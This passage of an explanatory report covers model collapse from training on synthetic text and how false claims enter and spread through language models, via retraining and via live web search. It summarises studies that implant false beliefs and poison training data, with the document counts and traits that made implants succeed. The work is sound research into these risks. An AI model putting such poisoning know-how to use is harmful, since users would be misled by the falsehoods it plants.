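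This example is weaker evidence of forgotten facts than it seems. The question came with a historical passage containing the evidence needed to answer it, so the model may have become worse at reading rather than forgotten what it knew. Also, all three runs should have begun with the same unmodified model, but in the published answers that model chose correctly in two runs and wrongly, with a probability of 0.907, in the third.

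The accuracy scores also depended on the format of the prompt. When half the training text was synthetic, accuracy on US history questions collapsed by the sixth model generation if the prompt included worked examples, but held up until about the eighth if it asked for a short answer. Since the prompt format can't change what a model has stored, some of the apparent loss of knowledge was a reduced ability to handle the format of the test.

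### When variety shrinks before the scores get worse

Perplexity can even improve while a model is getting narrower. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, shows this with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model about the size of OPT-125m. Zhang tracked its entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, along with its perplexity on real text:

| Model generation | Entropy | Perplexity |
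|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 |

If Zhang used natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.48 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 32 tokens, and 2.12 to choosing among about 8. By the third model generation, GPT-2 had lost most of its variety, but its perplexity was still better than at the start. Common words and phrases dominate the average used to calculate perplexity, so a model can lose unusual ones for a while before its score gets worse.

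Zhang repeated the experiment five times with a smaller model trained on short children's stories. In all five runs, the hidden narrowing began before visible collapse, at a median of four model generations compared with six.

That order depends partly on the definitions. Zhang mostly dates the narrowing from when entropy falls below half its starting value, but counts a collapse as visible only when perplexity exceeds five times its lowest level. By these definitions, GPT-2 started to narrow at model generation 4 and collapsed visibly at generation 7. But its perplexity doubled at generation 4, so anyone tracking perplexity would have noticed a problem just as early. The steady fall in entropy from the first round is a more useful warning than Zhang's threshold.

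The training schedule may also explain some of the delay. In the experiments with children's stories, the planned share of synthetic text rose from 25% to 50% to 75%, and reached 100% only in the fourth model generation. Until then, the remaining human text may have kept perplexity low. GPT-2's perplexity also jumped in the fourth generation, as one would expect if its training followed the same schedule.

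Even so, Zhang's results are a good reason to measure variety directly. The damage also became harder to repair in later rounds. After brief training with 0.5% human text, the fourth-round model's perplexity fell to 57, while the eighth-round model's fell only to 124.

### Lost knowledge or false beliefs?

Learning from synthetic text can harm a model's knowledge in two ways. The model may lose a true claim, meaning it no longer gives that claim much probability, or it may acquire a false belief, meaning it consistently prefers one particular false claim. In the hypothetical case of the invented paper "Dekker and Rowe (2017)", a model that has lost knowledge can't name a real paper on wound healing, while a model with a false belief names the invented one every time.

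Random sampling alone does not favour false claims over true ones. Suppose 5% of the statements about some question are wrong and each model copies a random sample of the previous model's statements. In the simplest mathematical model that Shumailov and colleagues analyse, only one version survives in the end, and each version's chance of surviving equals its original share. The wrong answer has a 5% chance of taking over and a 95% chance of disappearing. Averaged over many such questions, the share of false statements stays at 5%.

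Errors grow on average only if models add new ones or reproduce false versions disproportionately often. Le's equations show how quickly new copying errors add up. If each model retains 95% of the knowledge in its predecessor and nothing restores the rest, about 60% (0.95^10) remains after ten rounds. Knowledge is lost much faster this way than through sampling error in a large data set, so the accuracy of each copy matters far more than the amount of text.

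Most of the experiments measure what models lose and provide little evidence about false beliefs. Perplexity, entropy and counts of rare words do not test any particular fact. The accuracy scores from Keisha and colleagues do, but it is hard to distinguish a lost fact from a false belief with a multiple-choice test, because a model that has lost the fact still has to choose an answer. If it guesses among four options, it will be right about 25% of the time. A model with a false belief should instead give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

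The answer about the Spanish looks like a false belief, since the model repeated it from the sixth to the twelfth model generation. Another published example looks more like instability. Asked what the mudras in Buddhist art are, the model correctly chose hand gestures at first, switched to religious clothing in the second generation, was right again from the fourth to the eighth, and was wrong in the tenth. It can't have lost the fact completely in the second generation if it answered correctly in the fourth.

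Shabgahi and colleagues use a more direct test, which compares the probabilities a model gives to a true and a false continuation of the same passage. A model with no information about the subject should give the true one the higher probability about half the time. A score well below half would be evidence that the model has learned falsehoods, provided the false continuations don't read more naturally.

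Le measured one kind of error, repeating outdated claims, by inventing 2,000 people who each lived in one of 50 cities. Every chain of models included at least 10% fresh data, so the test didn't cover models that learn only from earlier models. With 30% fresh data and nobody moving, the models gave the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% for models trained only on fresh data. When each person had a 40% chance of moving between model generations, 8% of the answers named a city where the person used to live. That figure rose to 21% when each model started from the previous model's parameters instead of the pretrained version. These errors began as true claims that later models kept copying after they were out of date. The test doesn't show whether models also settle on cities where a person never lived.

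*Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) comes closer to measuring fabrication. It compares two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, trained for four generations on their predecessors' answers, with a control group trained on the original human answers each time. The control matters because repeated training alone could do damage. In the models trained on synthetic answers, the accompanying medical text supported a smaller share of answers over time. An unsupported answer may well be a fabrication, but the decline does not show that later models repeated earlier models' fabrications.

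Lost knowledge can also produce false claims directly, because a model that no longer recognises something may report that it isn't there. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) examined models trained on AI-written medical records. Rare but dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung, disappeared from the synthetic text. The models kept writing reassuring reports, and the rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%. Physicians who did not know where the documents came from judged them clinically useless after two model generations.

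## Does the compounding continue when human text stays in the mix?

Errors can stop growing if developers keep the original human text and add synthetic text to it. Researchers call this accumulation, and it is more realistic than replacing the human text. But a model whose average error stays limited can still fail to improve, lose rare knowledge or repeat outdated facts.

### Why keeping old data limits the error

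Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from d inputs by giving each input a weight. The first model learns from T real examples. It then produces T synthetic examples, which contain random noise with variance σ², and the next model learns from those. Under replacement it sees nothing else, while under accumulation it also sees all the earlier examples. After n model generations, the expected squared errors are:

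replacement: error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The fraction in both formulas is the error of the first model, which was trained only on real data. Under replacement, each later model adds the same amount of error. Under accumulation, the additions shrink so quickly that the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The squares arise because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The second batch makes up half of the data, so its noise shifts the model's weights half as far as it would alone. The third makes up a third, so its noise shifts them a third as far. Squaring these shifts gives 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Apart from its noise, a new batch changes nothing, because it follows the predictions the model already learned from the older data.

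This table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's error. The last column is an approximation for a model that receives the same amount of data, all of it real:

| Model generations | Replacement | Accumulation | Only real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

After 100 model generations, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, but the error is just 63% higher than at the start.

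The growing amount of data explains part of this result. If each model learns from a larger batch than the last, but the batch is entirely synthetic, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which reaches about 5.2 after 100 model generations and keeps rising slowly. More synthetic data therefore slows the compounding, while keeping the old data stops it. These formulas describe averages over many runs. For linear regression and bell curves, *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that practically every individual run collapses unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data are kept.

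Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters. They trained each one from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had it generate a new collection of the same size. Under replacement, the models got steadily worse at predicting stories they had not seen. By the eighth round, one produced the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, later models predicted the stories at least as well as the first model.

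This is good evidence that accumulation preserves simple, coherent English, but weak evidence that it preserves knowledge. TinyStories is a set of children's stories, which contain few facts, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, so even the "real" data were synthetic. In a similar test on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

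### Why larger data sets may stop helping

A hundred times as much real data would have reduced the error to about a hundredth. With accumulated synthetic data, the error never falls below its starting level. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, examined this lack of improvement, again using linear regression. If a share s of the n training examples is synthetic, and n is much larger than d:

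error ≈ σ²d/n + s²c²

Here c² is the squared error of the model that wrote the synthetic examples. Adding data reduces the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, because more examples from the same model repeat its mistakes. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even a tiny share of synthetic data can eventually stop larger data sets from helping. They gave 1% as an example in the first version of the paper and 0.1% in the ICLR 2025 version.

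These shares are less harmful than they sound. At 0.1%, the second term is a millionth of the synthetic source's error. If σ² and c² are equal, it becomes the larger term only when there are more than a million examples for every input. At 10%, it is a hundredth of the source's error, and at 50% a quarter. Given enough data, a model that learns from an equal mixture is therefore much more accurate than the model that wrote the synthetic half. "Collapse" in this paper means that progress stops, which is far milder than the gibberish that models produce under replacement.

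Dohmatob and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 models trained on a mix of original children's stories and stories generated by another GPT-2 model. The synthetic stories reduced the benefit of additional data. The researchers expected improvement to eventually stop or become very slow, but the experiment did not reach that point. Larger models were not a reliable remedy. When all the training text was synthetic, they did better than smaller ones with less than about 10 billion tokens but worse with more than about 30 billion.

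The two results address different questions, and an error that levels off is consistent with both. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error stays below a limit from one model generation to the next. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the error stops falling as the amount of data grows, when the share and quality of the synthetic part stay constant.

In practice, the synthetic share and the quality are both likely to change. If newer models write more accurately, c² falls and further progress becomes possible. If the synthetic share doubles while the quality stays the same, the second term quadruples.

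### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Whether an error that levels off counts as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 research papers, some of which used several at once. They then predicted what would happen to leading models that learn from a growing web of human and synthetic text:

| What "collapse" can mean | Forecast |
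|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| Average error rises at all | No separate forecast |
| Average error grows without limit | Will not happen |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No separate forecast |
| More data help less than they used to | May happen |
| Whole types of content vanish or blur together | Will happen, to an unknown extent |
| Rare content vanishes | Will happen, to an unknown extent |
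| Models produce content with no basis in the original data | No forecast |

Researchers have disagreed about the same graph because they define collapse differently. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The experimenters called this a collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

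Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both the accumulation paper and the review of definitions, so the review is not an independent endorsement of accumulation. But the review's forecast is based largely on facts that anyone can check, such as the growth of training sets. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens to train its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third.

Developers may eventually have more accumulated text than they can train on. If they train on a fixed-size sample of it, the error still seems to level off in experiments, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof for that case.

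The last definition in the table is the closest to fabrication. Limits on the average error reveal little about it, because that average mostly reflects ordinary wording.

### What if people keep writing?

In the accumulation experiments, real data was added only once, at the start. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, add real data in every round. Each new batch contains a fixed share α of real examples, the latest model generates the rest, and the next model is trained on everything collected so far.

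Their theorem requires α to stay above zero. It also assumes that a model with only real data would approach the truth at a rate of 1/n^p, where n is the number of examples and p depends on the type of model. After t rounds:

distance from the truth ≤ constant × t^(−min(p, α))

If p and α are equal, the bound has an additional logarithmic factor.

A simplified case shows why the share of real data in each batch, α, limits how fast the error falls. Suppose each model copies its training data perfectly, including its average error, D. The next batch then has an average error of (1 − α)D, because its synthetic part has error D and its real part has none. Adding it as batch number k multiplies the average error of the collection by 1 − α/k, so each batch makes less difference as the collection grows. Over t rounds, these factors multiply to roughly t^(−α).

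The guaranteed improvement can be extremely slow. If p is 0.5, halving the distance takes four times as many rounds when 60% of each batch is real, about ten times as many at 30%, and 1,024 times as many at 10%. Such a guarantee has little practical use when a new model generation takes months. The formula is only an upper limit, so a model could improve faster, but in simulations with simple distributions the actual rates were broadly similar to the predicted ones.

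The theorem also doesn't cover the usual way of training language models, which is to maximise the probability of the training text, so the evidence for language models is experimental. Wang and colleagues took a pretrained GPT model with 125 million parameters and trained it for 50 rounds on about a million tokens per round, using Wikipedia articles as the human text. With no human text, the output lost nearly all its variety and perplexity rose, but with 10% human text, the output stayed varied and perplexity kept falling.

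That result is encouraging, but each model started training from its predecessor's parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading developer that trained successive models this way. The experiment also did not test particular facts.

Fresh data help only to the extent that they are accurate. If the human text has a lasting bias, the theorem predicts that the models will converge on the biased version. If the bias fades, how fast it fades also limits progress. The theory also depends on a clear division between human and synthetic text, which is disappearing as people write more documents with models.

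### Can a single human data point prevent collapse?

In 2026 several news outlets reported that very little human data could prevent model collapse. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* described a single human-made data point as enough, even if AI had produced all the others. The claim comes from a theoretical paper in *Physical Review Letters*. In its preprint, *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, which are statistical models completely described by a limited set of parameters, such as a bell curve or the probability that a coin lands heads.

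Suppose a model estimates how often a coin lands heads, simulates a million tosses at that rate, and makes a new estimate from them. If this is repeated, chance will eventually bring the estimate to 0% or 100%, where it stays because the simulated tosses no longer include the other outcome. Adding one real toss to every round prevents the estimate from getting stuck, because a real toss can always bring the missing outcome back.

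But an estimate that doesn't get stuck can still be very inaccurate. Jangjoo and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run behaviour of these models. For a fair coin and one real toss per round, it implies that every estimate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With 100 real tosses per round, the typical error is about 3.5 percentage points, the same as for a single sample of 200 real tosses alone. As long as the simulated tosses greatly outnumber the real ones, adding more simulated tosses doesn't change the long-run accuracy.

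One human data point per round therefore prevents only the most extreme form of collapse, in which all variety disappears. It would not preserve millions of separate facts. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes the models in the study as much simpler than language models and mentions similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have so many parameters that they operate under very different conditions.

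*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves, for a different class of models, that if the models favour likely outputs too strongly, variety can disappear even when a limited amount of outside data arrives in every round.

### How much knowledge survives?

Le estimates how much a chain of models knows once fresh data and copying losses balance. The equation follows a single piece of knowledge, such as a rare word or the city where a person lives. Fresh data supply it with probability φ. If they don't, the next model can still learn it from synthetic text, provided that the previous model knew it, the copy is faithful (probability σ) and the fact has not changed in the meantime (probability 1 − u). If q is the share of such items that a model knows, then:

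next q = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q

Repeated rounds bring q to a level at which it no longer changes:

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

Suppose fresh data supply 40% of the items and copying preserves 90%, so φ = 0.4 and σ = 0.9. If no facts change, the models settle at 0.4/0.46, or 87% of the items. If 10% of the facts change between model generations, the models settle at 78%. Without fresh data, the same copying loss would eventually leave nothing, even if no facts changed. Fresh data therefore hold the loss at a fixed size instead of letting it compound.

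Le tested this first on the simple word model of Darwin's text from the previous section, this time with different shares of fresh data. After 12 model generations, the training text and the models had changed as follows:

| Training text | Rare words kept | Perplexity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| No fresh data | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh data | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh data | 75% | 1.6 times |
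| 50% fresh data | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All past data kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

The results for *Moby-Dick* were similar, with 73% of rare words kept when 30% of the data was fresh. Accumulation always keeps 100% of them, because the original text never leaves the collection. Perplexity still rose by 30%, so keeping every word did not protect the model from errors in the added text.

The share of fresh text differs from φ. On Darwin's text, a sample that makes up 30% of the training data contains about 40% of the rare words, and a 10% sample contains 15%. But the chain with 10% fresh data kept 49% of its rare words, more than three times what the latest fresh sample supplied. The synthetic text carried the others forward from earlier rounds, so it preserved some rare words while also introducing errors.

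OPT-125m followed a similar pattern. Its perplexity rose from 47 to 102 without fresh data, but levelled off at 68 with 10% fresh data, 56 with 30% and 52 with 50%. Adding 10% fresh data prevented more than half of the increase. The training text kept 59% of its rare words without fresh data, 69% with 10%, 81% with 30% and 89% with 50%.

OPT-125m's pretraining could have hidden some of the loss, so Le repeated the test on 20,700 research abstracts that people wrote after that pretraining. Even when 30% of their training data was fresh, the later models gave about 38% less probability to rare words in human text, and about 19% less to common words, than models trained only on fresh data did. These gaps remained after the decline had levelled off.

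### When the facts change

New vocabulary makes copying less useful but rarely makes it wrong. In one test, Le gradually moved the source of fresh data through Darwin's and Melville's books, so new words kept appearing. The models missed many of these words because their predecessors had never seen them. To keep 80% of the rare words that an entirely fresh text would contain, a chain of models needed about 30% fresh data when the source stayed the same and about 45% when it changed completely in every round.

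A changed fact is more harmful, because the old version becomes false and the models may keep copying it. A second equation from Le tracks these outdated claims. With φ = 0.4 and σ = 0.9, a model in an unchanging world has 87% of the facts right and lacks the other 13%. If 10% of the facts change between model generations, the model still lacks 13%, but it has only 78% right and an outdated version of the remaining 9%.

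Le's test with the 2,000 fictional people from the previous section measured this directly. "Restarted" models each began from the pretrained OPT-125m, and "continued" models from their predecessor's parameters. With 30% fresh data, they gave these answers about where people lived:

| People who move between model generations | Restarted models: current city | Restarted models: outdated city | Continued models: current city | Continued models: outdated city |
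|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models trained only on fresh data gave the current city for 53% to 55% of the people in all three cases. When nobody moved, the continued models did better, because each one added new facts to those it had already stored. That advantage disappeared as people moved, because the stored facts included more and more old addresses.

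Models trained with a smaller share of fresh data also gave more outdated answers. When 40% of people moved between model generations, restarted models with 50% fresh data gave the current city for 23% of people and an outdated one for 7%. With 10% fresh data, they gave the current city for 4% and an outdated one for 10%. A 40% rate of change is extreme for most facts, though perhaps not for prices or sports results.

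Le's equations predicted these results well for the restarted models. Le estimated φ and σ from the chains in which nobody moved, then predicted the other chains without further adjustment. For people who appeared a few times in each training text, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for the share of correct answers and 1.5 for the share of outdated answers. The method failed for the people mentioned most often, because the models forgot them too slowly for Le to estimate φ and σ separately. The equations also described the continued models poorly.

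Accumulation protects rare knowledge by keeping every old document, but it may also make outdated claims more persistent, because those documents include human-written statements that have since become false. Le did not test accumulation with changing facts. If an old address appears on a thousand archived pages and the new one on ten, a model that doesn't account for dates is likely to favor the old one.

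## How does a single false claim enter a model and spread?

A model can improve overall and still learn a particular falsehood, because one claim barely affects its average score. MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions, so one more wrong answer lowers a model's score by less than 0.01 percentage points. Most false claims don't come up in the test.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and trained other copies of the same models in a matching way on the true capitals. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. In a separate run with one of the eight, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the copy trained on false capitals scored 0.31 points lower on MMLU than the copy trained on true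 ones, a difference that chance could explain. Both copies scored about four points below the original model, so the additional training lowered the score far more than the falsehoods did.

### How repetition teaches a fact

Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text. If pages disagree about a fact, then as a rough approximation:

probability of the false version ≈ false statements / (false statements + true statements)

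Suppose 100 pages give the wrong capital for France and 100,000 give the right one. A model trained on them gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.1%, so it will almost never state it. Now suppose only ten pages mention a fire in a small village, and eight of them give the same wrong date. The model gives that date a probability of 80%, and a chatbot that always picks the most likely answer will repeat it every time. These figures are invented, and ten pages may be too few for a model to learn any date. But if it does learn the wrong date, very little in its training text contradicts it.

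Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how much repetition it takes to overturn what a model already knows. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B separately on each of 24 invented claims, using machine-written documents that treated the claim as true. When they varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000, the models typically began to answer in line with the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens.

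Models adopted a claim much more readily when the documents stated it clearly and agreed on the details, while making the documents more realistic had little effect. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody. A good journal may therefore carry little more weight in training than a careless blog, but the question isn't settled, because earlier research found that models can learn to favour sources that look reliable.

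Plausible claims were the easiest to implant. A model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. With more plausible claims, the models usually failed to find the error. A statistical test of a smaller Llama model's internal activity could not distinguish most of the false claims about recent events from true ones.

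A language model's fabrications are usually plausible, so later models should learn one fairly easily if enough pages repeat it. Most invented references aren't repeated on enough pages for this to happen.

### How much false text is enough?

A small share of false text in the training data can be enough to do harm. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues added medical misinformation to the Pile, a public collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where Oermann works, replacing as little as 0.001% of the text significantly increased the risk of harmful answers, and the usual medical benchmarks did not detect the affected models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%.

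Even 0.001% of a large training set is a lot of text. In a set of 15 trillion tokens, the size Meta used for Llama 3, it amounts to 150 million tokens, or about 300,000 documents of the length Slocum and colleagues used. The misinformation also covered whole medical topics, not one claim.

Slocum and colleagues' experiment used a much smaller amount, 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but the model was trained on them after its ordinary training had ended, in a mixture that was normally about half false documents. On the web, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others, so neither study shows how many web pages it takes for a false claim to enter a model.

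Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said New South Wales police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up less than 2% of the training text, and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 false reports.

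Only seven of those 15 answers gave the false figure 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers. In a follow-up with specially written passages, the phrase "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58% of answers even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the number as 183 but described the charges accurately never led to it. The experiments used one model and three runs per condition, and the number of false answers varied from 2 to 8 out of 12 between runs.

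Correcting false text before training prevents most of the damage. When Tian and Rizoiu instead trained the model on corrected versions of the Facebook posts, only 3 of its 36 answers reported arson arrests.

A model that has already learned a falsehood is harder to correct. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, but the models' belief in the false claims fell only slightly. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with capitals, further training on text that left out the countries in question did not remove the false answers. Training on the true capitals restored the right answers to direct questions, but some models still could not use them in a game where a program picks a capital from eight cities. The program relies only on the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital of France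 is one of four named cities. Models that had first learned false capitals in place of true ones, and then received the correction, led the program to the right city 11% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that received the same correction without the earlier false training did so 88% of the time.

The damage was much smaller when the training text contained true statements alongside the false ones, as the web usually does. In that case, the corrected models led the program to the right city 83% of the time.

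Training on one false claim may also make a model more likely to accept others. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact got worse at telling the two apart, while their accuracy on three general benchmarks hardly changed. The decline may be partly a side effect of training intensively on one subject, which ordinary training on web text does not involve.

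### A nonsense phrase from two old papers

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is the best-documented case of a falsehood that models learned in training. No such technique exists. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to two 1950s papers printed in columns. Digitisation software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* identifies one of the papers as a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls.

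The phrase appeared again in two papers by Iranian scientists, in 2017 and 2019. This was probably a separate accident, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

To find out when models learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-2 and BERT, both released before 2020, did not produce it, but GPT-3, released in 2020, did so consistently, as did later models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models completed the text without searching the web, so they must have learned the phrase in training. Snoswell and colleagues infer from what is known about each model's training data that the most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, so it may simply have memorised more.

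By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Its use increased in the 2020s, which is consistent with authors getting it from chatbots, but some may have made the same translation error or copied it from an earlier paper. The completion test is also limited, because a model that continues a passage from the original paper with the phrase may only have memorised that passage, and might not suggest the technique to someone asking how to photograph bacteria.

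Before researchers noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", nobody had any reason to write that no such technique exists, so the training text contained nothing that contradicted it, unlike most false claims about well-known subjects. Now that people have written about the mistake, a filter that removed every page with the phrase would also remove the corrections.

### An invented disease and a machine-written encyclopedia

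In the spring of 2024, chatbots began to describe "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her colleagues had made it up only weeks earlier to see whether chatbots would repeat it. They published the first blog post about it in mid-March, then put two fake research papers on a preprint server in late April and early May. In the papers they thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and in at least one they stated that the paper was entirely made up.

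According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was already calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers responded to questions that described the symptoms without naming the disease.

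The chatbots that repeated the claim in April most likely found it through live web search. The first blog post was only weeks old, and developers normally need months to collect text, train a model and release it. The second paper cannot have contributed to the April answers, because the server did not post it until 6 May. The web search explanation is an inference from these dates. Chatbots that repeated the claim in later years could also have learned it in training.

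The claim also reached the scientific literature when a paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited one of the fake preprints. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. The server withdrew the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, on 10 April 2026, according to its notice. That was 704 days after posting it and three days after *Nature* reported on the experiment. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after that report. Such a quick change is easier to explain if the chatbots were finding the news by searching.

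The route is clearer for Grokipedia, a model-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. In January 2026, the *Guardian* found that ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.2, was citing Grokipedia as a source. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* lists answers about the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and about the British historian Richard Evans. The citations are good evidence of live search, since ChatGPT was pointing to pages as the basis for its answers.

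Rahul M (2026) notes in *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* that the citations to Grokipedia appeared mainly on obscure or sensitive topics. Few other pages cover obscure topics, so a false claim in Grokipedia would be more likely to reach the answer unchallenged. A citation to Grokipedia does not prove that an answer was false, because a machine-written page can be accurate.

### How search spreads a claim without retraining

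A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim as soon as a search engine lists the page containing it. A program retrieves the page and adds its text to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from that text. The model itself doesn't change. If a user publishes the answer, the next search may find two pages that appear to agree.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, simulated this loop with three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. They started with a pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, some optimistic and some pessimistic. In every round, each model read a random half of the pool, wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin, and added it to the pool. After 60 rounds, the models had written 90% of the 200 posts in the pool. The distance in meaning between the three models' answers fell from more than 20 to about 5, and by the end all three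 were writing nearly the same sentence.

The experiment shows that models can converge without retraining, but it does not show a falsehood spreading, because nobody can yet check a forecast about Bitcoin. Some of the convergence may come from the experiment's design. The models read 10 posts each in the first round and about 100 in the last, and two random halves of a large pool resemble each other more than two random halves of a small one. A real search engine ranks pages instead of choosing them at random, which could hide a false claim or put it in every answer.

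A false claim that a model finds through search is probably easier to correct than one it learned in training. When Slocum and colleagues put false claims in the prompt, the models used them in many tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on the same claims usually defended them, and more time to reason made almost no difference. Sutradhar and Roger found that when an ordinary Qwen model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. A reader can check that source unless the user publishes the claim without it.

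*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, argues that for medical tools that search, retrieved material is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. The review is concerned with hidden instructions in documents, but false facts are also a more immediate problem in search than in training, because they can affect an answer as soon as they are retrieved.

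### Does each copy cause more than one new copy?

A false claim keeps spreading by itself if each published copy causes, on average, more than one new published copy before someone corrects or removes it. Epidemiologists use the same test for infections. For a claim that spreads through chatbots, the number is:

R = answers per month that repeat the claim because of one copy × share that users try to publish × share that nobody catches × months online

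Suppose an article cites the invented paper "Dekker and Rowe (2017)", and chatbots that find the article repeat the reference in 20 answers a month. One user in 100 puts it in a manuscript, nobody catches it in 80% of those manuscripts, and each published copy stays uncorrected for 10 months. Each copy then causes an average of R = 20 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 new ones. Because R is above 1, the claim spreads, with 2.56 new copies in the second round and about 10 in the fifth.

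All four figures are invented, and only two of them have a measurement that comes close:

| Input | Invented figure | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per month because of one copy | 20 | None |
| Share that users try to publish | 1% | None |
| Share that nobody catches | 80% | About 79% of fabricated references got past arXiv's moderators |
| Months before correction or removal | 10 | About 23 months for one bixonimania preprint |

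The measured lifetime comes from a single, deliberately planted document. Many copies probably last longer, since Topaz's audit found that journals had not corrected 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references. But a paper that stays online for years will cause fewer new copies if chatbots stop finding it.

Small changes can move R across the threshold of one. If someone corrected each copy after five months instead of ten, R would fall to 0.8, and the claim would eventually die out. Even when R is below one, a single copy leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies, including itself, which is five copies at 0.8 and 20 at 0.95. A claim with an R above one can also die out. If new copies appear independently and at random, a claim with an R of 1.6 has about a 36% chance of dying out, usually because the first few copies happen to cause no others.

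R also changes as a claim spreads. Ten pages with the same false claim lead to fewer than ten times as many false answers as one page, because they are relevant to the same users' questions, and this lowers R. But repetition can also raise R, since a chatbot may treat several matching pages as confirmation, and a reader who looks up an invented reference may find an entry for it in Google Scholar.

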